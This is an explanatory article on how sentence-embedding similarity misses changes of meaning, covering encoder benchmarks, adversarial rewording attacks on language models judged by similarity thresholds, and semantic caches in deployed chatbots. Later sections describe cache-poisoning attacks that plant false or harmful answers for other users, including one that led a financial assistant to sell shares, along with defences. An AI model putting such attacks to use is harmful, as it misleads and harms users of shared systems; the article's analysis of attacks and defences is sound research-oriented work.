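Zhang, Baldridge and He created *PAWS* ("Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling", 2019) to test models on such sentences. The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Other pairs do mean the same thing, so a model can't pass the test by counting shared words. Frias observes in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) that models fail on the pairs with different meanings until they train on such pairs.

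PAWS doesn't cover the opposite case, in which a faithful rewording shares few words with the original. Frias argues that tests need both cases, because in ordinary writing a reversed instruction tends to share more words with the original than a faithful rewording does. People can reverse an instruction by adding or changing one word, but they usually replace many words when they restate it. In Frias's examples, a reversed instruction and the original had about 72% of their combined vocabulary in common, compared with about 6% for a full restatement.

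Frias measured the effect with nine encoder set-ups on two tasks, using the area under the *ROC curve* (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful rewording scores higher than a randomly chosen changed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the changed sentences shared most words with the original and the faithful ones shared few, AUROC was 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning that every changed sentence scored higher than every faithful one.

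The results were much better when Frias compared faithful and reversed sentences that shared the same number of words with the original, with the two strongest encoders reaching 0.79 to 0.90. Their embeddings evidently do change when the meaning is reversed, but differences in wording can easily have a larger effect. The best threshold differed by a median of 0.26 between sentences with high and low word overlap, so no single threshold works well for both. The test had only ten pairs of each kind for each task, all written by one language model, so the figures are imprecise.

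### Tests of current encoders

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 encoders on several kinds of small change. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph, and writes a new sentence from the result. An encoder should score the original as closer to a paraphrase than to the altered sentence. The table shows how often the encoders failed to do so.

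| Change | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "good" becomes "bad" | 31% |
| Negation | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | "the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake" | 21% |
| Missing detail | "the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the snake bites" | 10% |
| More general word | "penguin" becomes "bird" | 9% |

These encoders do better than guessing, which would fail half the time, so they do detect many changes. But the results depended heavily on how many words the genuine paraphrase shared with the original. With paraphrases from PAWS, several encoders scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. The best score fell to 0.80 with paraphrases from ChatGPT, which used more varied wording. A similarity check on real prompts is more like the ChatGPT case, because useful rewordings often change many words.

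Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended this method to more than 275 languages in *ALEE*. They gave encoders a sentence in one language and two English sentences, one a correct translation and the other altered. The encoder LaBSE, which came second overall, chose the correct translation 87.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the easiest change to detect, although it had been among the hardest in Li and colleagues' English test.

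A likely reason is that neither English sentence shares many words with a sentence in another language, so word overlap can't favour the altered one. LaBSE's results fit this explanation, as it scored only 0.54 on the varied English paraphrases in *Sentence Smith*. The comparison is rough, because the tests use different measures and LaBSE's developers designed it to match translations. In both studies, however, the altered sentence differed from the original in only one controlled respect.

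A change to a single sentence was harder to detect in a paragraph than in isolation. On the dataset that had both, average accuracy fell by 16% for paragraphs. The toy calculation has the same pattern, which is a concern for long prompts because one sentence often determines the task.

Numbers are even harder for encoders. Deng, Duan and colleagues (*Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and were at chance on four-digit whole numbers.

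This test is stricter than an equivalence check needs to be. To notice that 2p had become 3p, an encoder would only need to register that the two numbers differ. It could do the same for 20 and 5 without representing which of them exceeds 15. But Frias found that changed quantities also cause trouble when the task is only to notice the change.

Frias tested a "drift guard", which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because they scored between 0.83 and almost 1. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients who reported chest tightness, and it scored 0.96. Raising the threshold high enough to catch them all would also have rejected faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

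Changes to quantities and units were among the worst cases, with AUROC values of 0.16 and 0.07 on two sets of examples. Weakening "must" to "should" gave values of 0 and 0.13. In these groups, then, the encoder usually scored the changed instructions as closer to the original than the faithful rewrites. Negation, at 0.43 and 0.44, was only slightly worse than chance. Frias tested one encoder in one system, so other encoders may do better.

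The role swaps in *Sentence Smith* are the clearest evidence for word order. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, also tested five commercial encoders on long documents. An encoder earned a high score if it placed a copy with typing errors closest to the original, a summary next, and a version with altered content or order, such as shuffled words, furthest away. The best encoder scored 0.319 out of 1 and the worst 0.011. However, the typing errors were severe and included deleting every tenth character, so the low scores may reflect too much sensitivity to spelling as well as too little to word order.

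### How far do better encoders close the gap?

Herel and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a *semantics-preserving encoder*, which averages the embeddings from seven text classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier trained to separate positive from negative reviews must distinguish "good" from "bad". The new encoder lowered the similarity of "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" from 0.90 to 0.63, and raised the similarity of the "good" and "tasty" versions from 0.89 to 0.95.

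The researchers then used it as the similarity check in TextFooler and asked five people whether the altered texts kept their meaning. On film reviews, 69% of the successful attacks kept the meaning, compared with 43% when USE was the check. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the figures were 42% and 8%. This is a large improvement, but many of the accepted texts still had a different meaning.

The method may also work less well outside reviews. Several of its classifiers were trained to recognise sentiment or emotion, which helps them separate "good" from "bad" but is unlikely to help them separate 2p from 3p. They use fastText, which normally averages word vectors as the toy encoder does, so they are likely to have trouble detecting swapped roles too.

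Another option is a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads both texts together. It can compare "withhold" directly with "administer" instead of comparing separate summaries of the two texts. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on negation in search. Each test item has two nearly identical documents, one of which contains a negation, and two queries that each match a different document. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries.

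| System | How it reads the texts | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Does not read them | 25% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Separately | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Separately | 39.0% |
| Jina reranker | Query and document together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | Query and both documents together | 77.3% |

Most encoders that read the texts separately did worse than random order. If two documents have nearly the same embedding, the same document tends to come first for both queries, and the system fails the item. Models that read the texts together did much better, although people pass every item. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer language models may well do better.

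A model that reads both prompts together can still miss a change of question. Frias replaced the drift guard's similarity score with a cross-encoder that judges entailment. The cross-encoder reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of examples but only 0.53 on a second set written in a separate session. With just 40 examples in the second set, the true value could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Joint reading also takes more compute, because the model has to run again for every pair, whereas a system can compute an embedding once and reuse it.

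Newer encoders built from large language models have brought smaller gains. In the numbers test, Deng and colleagues found that these encoders averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 51% for older types. In the NevIR test, GritLM-7B scored far higher than the rest of them, and several others of similar size scored below 20%.

Larger models do better within a family, but size doesn't make up for unsuitable training. Michail and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, with an instruction to represent every detail of the text. Accuracy rose from 69% for the smallest to 80% for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. LaBSE, whose training included hard negatives, scored 88% with fewer than 600 million. These averages cover many languages with little training data, so the ranking could differ for English prompts alone.

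Training on the missing distinctions is a more direct remedy. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) proposes training encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. van den Elsen and colleagues trained one ordinary encoder on NevIR's examples and raised its score from 11% to about 50%. But the improvement did not carry over to queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Of the four types of model they trained this way, only the cross-encoder improved on both kinds of negation. The ordinary encoder also became worse at general search, and began to rank documents about the wrong people above those that matched the name in the query.

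## How do changed questions get past a similarity check during an attack?

An attack usually generates many rewordings, discards those that score below a similarity threshold, and tries the rest on a model until its answer changes. Encoders give high scores to many rewordings that change the question, so some of these will pass. The attack is then likely to stop at one of them, because changing the question is the easiest way to change the answer.

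### The selection effect

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 rewordings pass the similarity check, of which 950 still ask the original question and 50 ask a different one. The check looks good because 95% of the rewordings it accepted are equivalent. Now suppose the model's answer changes for 80% of the changed questions, as it usually should, and for only 1% of the equivalent ones.

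| Rewording | Number that pass | Share that alter the answer | Apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed question | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Same question | 950 | 1% | 9.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 49.5 |

Of the 49.5 apparent successes, 40 come from changed questions, so about 81% are invalid. In general, the invalid share is:

invalid share = pc / (pc + (1 − p)e)

Here p is the share of accepted rewordings that change the question, c is the chance that a changed question alters the answer, and e is the chance that an equivalent rewording does.

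Halving the number of changed questions that pass the similarity check, from 50 to 25, only lowers the share of apparent successes that are invalid to 67%. This share rises as models improve. If 50 changed questions pass but equivalent rewordings alter the answer 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, about 98% of the apparent successes are invalid.

An attack may also have to move further from the original text when the model is more reliable. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a model mislabels a text. To make the older model Vicuna misjudge short film reviews, the attack changed 11% of the words on average, and the altered reviews had a similarity of 0.87 to the originals. GPT-4o was harder to fool, so the attack had to change 20% of the words, and the similarity fell to 0.79.

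Attacks also try many rewordings of each question. If a search draws 30 rewordings at random from the invented pool, it will find at least one apparent success for about 78% of questions, but an equivalent rewording that changes the answer for only 25%. A tester who trusted the similarity check would conclude that the model is about three times as fragile as it is.

Real searches use feedback instead of drawing at random, which can make the problem worse. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, describes a program that compares the partly rewritten prompt with the original at the end of each clause. If the similarity is below the threshold, the program chooses a closer replacement for the next word, and if it is above, a more distant one. The threshold is therefore a target as well as a limit, because the search keeps moving away from the original as long as the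 score stays above it.

### Raising the threshold

Sharma and colleagues ran one attack at six cosine similarity thresholds and measured how many of the apparent successes also passed a stricter check for equivalence. The attack, adapted from a jailbreak method called GCG, replaces words in a query and favours replacements that make the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. The targets were two small models, Gemma3-1b and Llama3.2-1b, which answered questions from FaithEval, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that contradicts common knowledge.

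In the table, "raw" is the success rate before the equivalence check, and "final" is the rate after it. All figures are shares of the questions attacked.

| Threshold | Gemma: raw | Gemma: rejected | Gemma: final | Llama: raw | Llama: rejected | Llama: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 100% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 100% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 92.9% | 7.1% | 100% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
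| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the rejection rate as a share of the raw successes, but the figures add up only as shares of all attacked questions. At 0.99, the checker rejected 60% of Gemma's attacked questions, or 75% of its raw successes. For Llama, it rejected 80% of the raw successes.

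Judged by similarity alone, with a threshold of 0.75, the attack appears to work every time on both models. The checker accepted only 6.7% of those attacks on Gemma and 15.4% on Llama. Even at 0.99, a far stricter threshold than most studies use, the checker rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes.

Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.99 for their main experiments because it gave the highest final success rate for both models. The evidence for that choice is weak, because the fractions are consistent with samples of only about 12 to 15 questions. Gemma's final rate would then have risen from one question in 15 to three in 15, and Llama's from two in 13 to two in 12, which is no real change. The high rejection rates are better supported because they appear at every threshold for both models.

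A looser threshold could produce fewer valid attacks, even though every rewording that passes at 0.99 also passes at 0.75. This is probably because the search settles on a rewording that changes the question's meaning. When the checker rejects that rewording, the search yields no valid attack, although one may have been available.

Some changed questions arguably got through both checks. In one of the paper's examples, the original query is for a company's total number of shares on a certain date, and Llama3.1-8B gives the correct figure. The attack changed "number of shares" to "number per share", and the model replied that it could not answer. Taken literally, the new query is for a different and rather unclear quantity, though a reader might guess what was meant. Such cases are more likely because the attack aims to get the reply "Unable to answer", and one way to get it is to ask something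 the document doesn't answer.

### Stricter limits on synonym attacks

This criticism of similarity checks goes back to 2020, when Morris and colleagues examined two synonym attacks on text classifiers. They showed crowd workers each original text beside its altered version and asked them to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's altered texts averaged 3.28, and those from Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70.

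The second result doesn't necessarily conflict with Alzantot and colleagues' own test, in which 92.3% of volunteers' responses matched the original sentiment, because the two tests measure different things. A film review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. A prompt can usually lose less of its meaning before its correct answer changes, because that answer depends on details.

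To match human judgement, Morris and colleagues then asked people which word swaps preserve meaning, and raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.90. They set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the meaning survived. They also added a grammar checker that rejected any swap that introduced an error. Finally, they removed each of the three limits in turn to see how much it mattered.

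| Attack success rate | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The grammar check made little difference once the other limits were in place, so most of the fall came from the limits on meaning, especially the one on single words. With all the limits, average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18.

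The last row is the most relevant to prompts, because a check on prompts normally compares whole texts. On IMDB reviews, a sentence threshold of 0.98 combined with a grammar check did not reduce the success rate when there was no word threshold. Length probably contributed. In Guo and colleagues' data, IMDB reviews average 215 words and the short film reviews average 20. In the toy encoder that averages word vectors, replacing four words out of 215 with unrelated ones gives a similarity of 0.981, which passes, while replacing one word out of 20 gives 0.95, which fails. But length can't be the whole explanation, because removing the word threshold also brought success back to 70% and 83% on two datasets of shorter texts, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

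In a random sample of ten attacks on reviews, the original TextFooler succeeded nine times and the version with stricter limits succeeded once. One attack that the stricter limits rejected changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a description of a film, and the classifier's label went from negative to positive. Another changed "powerful enough" to "pompous enough" in a description of a story's ability to grip the audience, and the label went from positive to negative. Both new labels are defensible for the reworded reviews. The attack that passed the stricter limits changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", which is awkward but doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

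Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Their results support this only for the narrow range of changes their limits allow. A similarity threshold of 0.98 also excludes many faithful rewordings, especially those that change the sentence structure, and the classifiers might have failed on some of them.

The study also shows how a lenient check can make an attack look better than its rivals. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues because TextFooler accepted worse substitutions. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, the earlier method succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the original ones.

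Later work found the same fault in other attacks. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes a survey in which people judged word swaps from four attacks. They tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. Two of the attacks take their replacements from a language model that predicts missing words, and such a model can suggest a word's opposite as well as its synonyms.

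Herel and colleagues proposed reporting a "real" attack success rate, which counts only attacks that people judge to have kept the original meaning. Estimating this rate takes a lot of work because people have to read the altered texts.

### Recent attacks that rely on similarity

Six years after Morris and colleagues' study, similarity is still a common test of whether an attack preserves meaning. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes an attack on both classifiers and chatbots, and measures preserved meaning by cosine similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder, the 2018 encoder that hardly separated "good" from "bad". *PivotAttack* (2026) also uses a similarity score to measure preserved meaning.

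Guo and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder both to guide their search and to evaluate its results. This is a weak test, because searching for texts with high similarity scores from one encoder also tends to select texts which that encoder scores too high. But they added two independent checks, which makes their study more informative than most.

In the first check, ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each of two datasets. Their labels matched the original labels 90.6% of the time for long film reviews but 70.4% for short ones. In the second check, GPT-4o labelled altered texts from a version of the attack that uses fewer queries. It gave the original label to 66.2% of the altered short reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones, so ordinary labelling errors explain only a small part of the mismatches.

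Guo and colleagues' attack scored higher than the four rival attacks they tested, and they take these results as confirmation that it preserves the original meaning. For short reviews, though, the results suggest that many of the attacks counted as successful changed the sentiment or made it unclear, so the target model may have been right to change its label in some of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues apply a similarity limit to questions, where small changes matter more. They count an attack as successful if the model's answer becomes wrong while similarity stays at or above 0.80, and they report no separate test of equivalence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 2.5%, which they report as a success rate of 90.9%. They told the models to answer without any working, which probably explains the low accuracy before the attack.

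One attack program replaces verbs and plural nouns with words that a language model predicts from the context. One example problem gives three amounts of fudge in pounds and asks for the total in ounces, which is 64. If the program replaced "ounces" with "pounds", which also fits the context, the correct answer would be 4. Changing one word in a problem of about 35 words would hardly lower a similarity score, but a model that correctly answered 4 would be marked wrong if the answer key still listed 64.

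Zhang and colleagues print one altered problem, and it has the same answer as the original. It changes "works in a hotel" to "is employed in a hotel" and makes similar swaps elsewhere. But without an equivalence check, we can't tell how many of the other successful attacks also keep the answer the same.

One result from Zhang and colleagues goes against the selection effect. When they lowered the similarity threshold from 0.80 to 0.30, attack success fell for all four models tested, although a looser limit should let more changed questions through. The samples may have been too small to be conclusive. Zhang and colleagues give the sample size as 1,000, but the GSM8K accuracies in their main results are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 questions.

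Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, also call edits semantically equivalent if they stay within similarity limits. However, their attack has another requirement that happens to guard against changed questions. They wanted to lower one model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without affecting its competitors, so they looked for edits that made the target model fail while two other models still chose the correct option. An edit that changed the question would probably have changed the other models' answers too.

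In one test with word swaps, the accuracy of the target, Mistral-7B, fell from 59% to 47%, and the other two models lost 5 and 6 points. With an extra requirement on the other models' answers, Mistral fell to 46%, while one of the other models kept its score and the other gained 2 points. In a separate experiment with whole-sentence paraphrases, the researchers relaxed a similar requirement that the other models keep their answers. The paraphrases then often drifted from the original questions, and the other models' scores fell further, with no notable change in the target's score. The similarity limits were evidently not enough to keep the questions the same.

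Agreement among other models is an imperfect check. All of them might repeat the original answer even when the question's meaning has changed. The check also excludes any valid rewording that causes several models to answer incorrectly, so it can't measure weaknesses that models share.

### Similarity as a first filter

The strongest argument for similarity scores is that they take little enough compute to screen every candidate in a word-by-word search, which is how Sharma and colleagues use them.

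A similarity filter can also catch errors that a language model misses. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on models that mark the part of an image that a text query describes. Some attacks turned simple queries into riddles. One replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something fluid that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. Language models accepted such paraphrases as valid, although a reader could easily take the description to mean oil or dressing. Such riddles are often different enough from the original that an encoder gives them a low similarity score.

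Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs of original and altered queries by hand and compared these labels with a language model's verdicts. Only 53% of the pairs that the model accepted were valid. They then added a similarity threshold of 0.825 and a rule that rejected changes to capital letters or final punctuation. This raised the valid share to 67%, but lowered the share of valid pairs that passed from 95% to 85%. Judging by the reported figures, the two filters together removed about 47 invalid pairs and 11 valid ones. The researchers don't report how much of the gain came from the similarity threshold alone.

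A first filter should have a fairly low threshold, because no later check can recover a faithful rewording that the filter has discarded. But the GCG experiment suggests that a low threshold can waste the search on changed questions if the equivalence check comes only at the end. One remedy is to check each apparent success for equivalence as soon as it appears and continue the search if it fails.

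Checking only the apparent successes for equivalence is practical because few rewordings change the model's answer. In the invented example, the equivalence checker would check about 50 apparent successes instead of all 1,000 rewordings. If it classified 90% of both the changed and the equivalent questions correctly, it would accept 4 of the 40 changed questions and about 8.6 of the 9.5 equivalent ones. The share of successes that are invalid would fall from 81% to 32%.

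## What happens when a deployed system treats similar prompts as the same?

A misleading similarity score leads researchers to misjudge how fragile a model is. Some commercial systems also use similarity to decide whether two prompts are the same, and their mistakes affect users directly. The main example is the semantic cache, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one.

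### How a cache reuses answers

Running a large model takes time and money, and people often ask for the same thing in different words. *MeanCache* (2024) estimates that about 31% of queries are repeats. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both offer semantic caching.

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The cache compares each new prompt with the stored prompt whose embedding is closest. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the cache reuses the stored prompt's answer, which is called a *hit*. Otherwise, the model answers the new prompt, and the cache stores that answer too.

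Suppose someone asks "Which city is Canada's capital?" and the model answers "Ottawa". When a second person asks "What is the capital of Canada?", the two questions' embeddings are close enough for a cache hit, so the second person gets the right answer without another run of the model.

In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's chatbot "Can I get a refund if I cancel 30 days before departure?", and the cache stores the answer "Yes, you will get a full refund." Another customer asks the same question about cancelling 3 days before departure, when the airline refunds nothing. Changing a number often barely changes an encoder's output, so the chatbot is likely to return the stored answer and wrongly promise a refund. The model can't correct the mistake because it never receives the second question.

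Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, call a hit valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new prompt. A hit can therefore be valid even if the prompts are not equivalent. For example, a stored answer that explained the whole refund policy would serve both airline prompts. A hit between equivalent prompts is invalid if the stored answer was wrong, such as "the Matterhorn" for the tallest mountain in the Alps.

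### The conflict between hits and collisions

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* compares a semantic cache to a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short code. In a secure hash function, flipping one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of one half. This *avalanche effect* makes it hard to design an input that produces the same code as another.

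A semantic cache saves money only if reworded prompts are close enough to the stored originals to match them. But this tolerance for rewording also makes it easier for a prompt with a different meaning to match a stored one, which the paper calls a *collision*. Lowering the similarity threshold produces more hits and more collisions.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the share of hits that are wrong:

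P(wrong given hit) ≥ 1 − P(reuse would be right) / P(hit)

Suppose a stored answer would be right for 30% of prompts, but the cache returns one for 40%. Out of 1,000 prompts, the cache returns 400 stored answers. At most 300 of them can be right, so at least 100, or a quarter, are wrong.

The bound is informative only when a cache has more hits than there are prompts it could answer correctly. If the hit rate in this example were 25%, the bound would be negative, and anywhere from none to all of the hits could be wrong. The bound therefore doesn't show that every useful cache must make mistakes. An ideal encoder would avoid the conflict by placing two prompts close together only if they could share an answer, but real encoders also place many other prompts close together.

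In one extreme case, the bound gives exactly the observed error rate. An article on InfoQ describes tests of a financial company's help system with 1,000 queries, ten versions each of 100 common questions. The cache started empty, with a threshold of 0.7. With two of the seven encoders, only the first query reached the model, and the cache returned its answer to the other 999. That answer was right for nine of them, presumably the other versions of the first question. The bound is 1 − 0.009/0.999, or 99.1%, which matches the 990 wrong answers out of 999 hits.

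### Planted answers

An attacker can cause collisions deliberately by getting a harmful answer into a shared cache and waiting for someone else's question to match it. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* tested this with 50 harmless questions, none of which produced a hit before the attack. Afterwards, the average hit rate was 86.9% on the open-source cache GPTCache, 80.6% on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft Azure.

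The attacker's prompts contained added text that no ordinary user would type. These results therefore show a weakness in the matching rule, but not how often natural rewordings collide.

Zhang and colleagues also tested more fluent prompts, which asked an ordinary question but steered the model towards a false answer. With no defence, 30% of prompts of one type and 80% of another led to a false answer that the cache would return to later users. These prompts weren't faithful rewordings either, because they included an extra instruction or claim.

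A planted answer can do more damage if software acts on it. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* describes a case study in which a user asked a financial assistant about market news. The question matched an entry that an attacker had planted, and the cached reply made the assistant place an order to sell 5,000 shares.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) measured wrong reuse on two public benchmarks created by Schroeder and colleagues. One has 60,000 chat prompts, including paraphrases from a language model, and the other has 150,000 web searches. All figures in the table are shares of all requests, not just of cache hits.

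| Threshold | Chat: hits | Chat: wrong answers | Search: hits | Search: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 40% of the cache hits on web searches were wrong. At 0.99, 13% were still wrong, and the cache answered only about one search in nine.

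These error rates are too high, because a hit counts as wrong whenever the benchmark puts the two prompts in different groups. Some of those pairs are plainly the same request, such as "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". After a human check, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that more than 80% of the supposed errors at similarities of 0.97 and above were acceptable reuses. Counting those as correct would lower the error rate at a threshold of 0.97 to about 1% or less on both benchmarks.

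The labels were more reliable at lower similarities. After the same correction, the error rate at a threshold of 0.80 is roughly 7% for chat and 22% for search. These estimates are uncertain because one person checked only 25 prompts of each kind per benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues found far more errors on the same benchmarks. At a threshold of 0.90, 84% of chat hits and 86% of search hits were invalid according to the labels. The difference is probably due partly to their smaller encoder and partly to what the cache stores. Xin and Abouelseoud added every request to the cache, even after a hit, so later prompts had more close matches to choose from. Many real caches store a prompt only after a miss, so one overly broad match can keep a better entry out.

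The InfoQ tests also suggest that a cache's contents affect its error rate. After the engineers tuned the threshold for each encoder, between 13.4% and 27.2% of queries still got a wrong answer. "I don't want this card anymore", for instance, had matched instructions for closing an investment account with a score of 0.887. The engineers then preloaded the cache with the 100 standard questions and 300 similar but different ones, and kept vague or misspelt queries out. The error rate fell to between 3.8% and 9.2%. The test queries were variations written for the test, so the rates may differ in live traffic.

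A better threshold can't remove all of these errors. Schroeder and colleagues found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect hits overlapped heavily, and that the best threshold varied widely between stored prompts. Raising the threshold also rejects good matches that share few words. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) gives the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which should get the same answer.

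### Defences against planted answers

*Salting* adds a secret string to every prompt before the encoder processes it, so an attacker can't predict the embeddings exactly. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, it lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked. Salting takes almost no extra computation, but the paper doesn't report how it affects ordinary hits.

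Salting is unlikely to prevent ordinary errors, because it adds the same string to both prompts. It could cause more of them by making the prompts more similar. In the toy encoder that averages word vectors, adding five shared words to two ten-word prompts raises their similarity from 0.96 to 0.97.

*Perplexity screening* flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of unrelated words. The cache can then be set not to store that text. But a question with a changed number is still fluent, so screening does not prevent ordinary errors.

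Zhang and colleagues compared several defences after adjusting each to reject about 5% of valid hits. The table shows how many of the planted entries each blocked.

| Defence | Prompts with added strings | Fluent prompts | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 96% | 24–37% | None |
| Salting | 100% | 38–61% | None |
| Perplexity screening | 43% | 2–5% | 79 ms |
| Mutual entailment | 88% | 68–69% | Not reported |
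| Language model as judge | 100% | 70–72% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion test | 98% | 82–96% | 0.02 ms |

Salting did much better in this comparison than in the earlier paper, but a higher threshold alone blocked nearly as many of the prompts with added strings, so much of the improvement probably came from adjusting the threshold. Fluent prompts were harder to stop without reading the two texts together. The language model did this fairly well, but it gave ten verdicts per hit and took more than four seconds, which cancels much of the benefit of a cache.

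Zhang and colleagues' own method, the deletion test, removes parts of the stored prompt and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new prompt. If it is, the stored prompt probably contains something extra. The cache then rejects the hit if the stored answer also seems to depend on the extra text. The main drawback is that each entry takes 11 to 104 kilobytes of storage.

However, this test catches few ordinary errors, because it checks for text added to a question and ordinary wrong matches often have none. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results imply that it rejected about 35% of the invalid chat hits and only 3% of the invalid search hits.

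Keeping a separate cache for each user stops an attacker's answer from reaching anyone else. It also leads to fewer cache hits, more runs of the model and duplicate entries, though *From Similarity to Vulnerability* gives no figures. Separate caches don't protect a customer who asks about cancelling 30 days before departure and then about cancelling 3 days before, because the second question may still get the first answer. AWS's *Best practices* suggests partly separating the cache with filters such as product, region or type of user. These can prevent matches between customers in different groups who need different answers, but not between two questions from the same group.

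### Checking a match before reusing it

A more direct remedy for ordinary errors is to check whether the stored answer suits the new prompt. Xin and Abouelseoud accepted matches with a similarity of at least 0.97 and rejected those below a lower limit, which they varied from 0.80 to 0.95. For matches in between, a cross-encoder read the new prompt together with the stored answer. They compared this method's hit rate with that of a fixed threshold that produced the same number of errors.

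A perfect checker would have raised the hit rate by up to 21 percentage points for chat and 28 for search. An ordinary cross-encoder raised it by only 1 to 3 points for chat, and for search it did slightly worse than the fixed threshold. After further training on examples from each benchmark, the best gains were 6.9 points for chat and 2.3 for search. The check added an average of 9 to 19 milliseconds per request.

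The extra training needs labelled examples (about 1,000 for search), which can go out of date. In several years of messages to Comcast's customer support, the share of matches suitable for reuse rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the test period. Training on the older messages made the checker worse, reducing its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68.

A simpler check is to reject a match if the main verbs differ. This would separate "How do I pause my subscription?" from "How do I cancel my subscription?", but it can't separate "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". When Xin and Abouelseoud combined this rule with the cross-encoder, the pairs that passed were no easier for the cross-encoder to judge, and on chat prompts they were harder.

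Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, and vCache keeps running the model until it has enough evidence that a stored answer is safe to reuse. Because of this caution, it misses many chances to reuse an answer. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested vCache alongside many other methods in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*. The table shows three of them, with a limit of one wrong answer per 100 queries.

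| Method | Chat: hits | Search: hits | Kept to the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | No |
| vCache | 16.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| Surplus | 25.5% | 6.9% | Yes |

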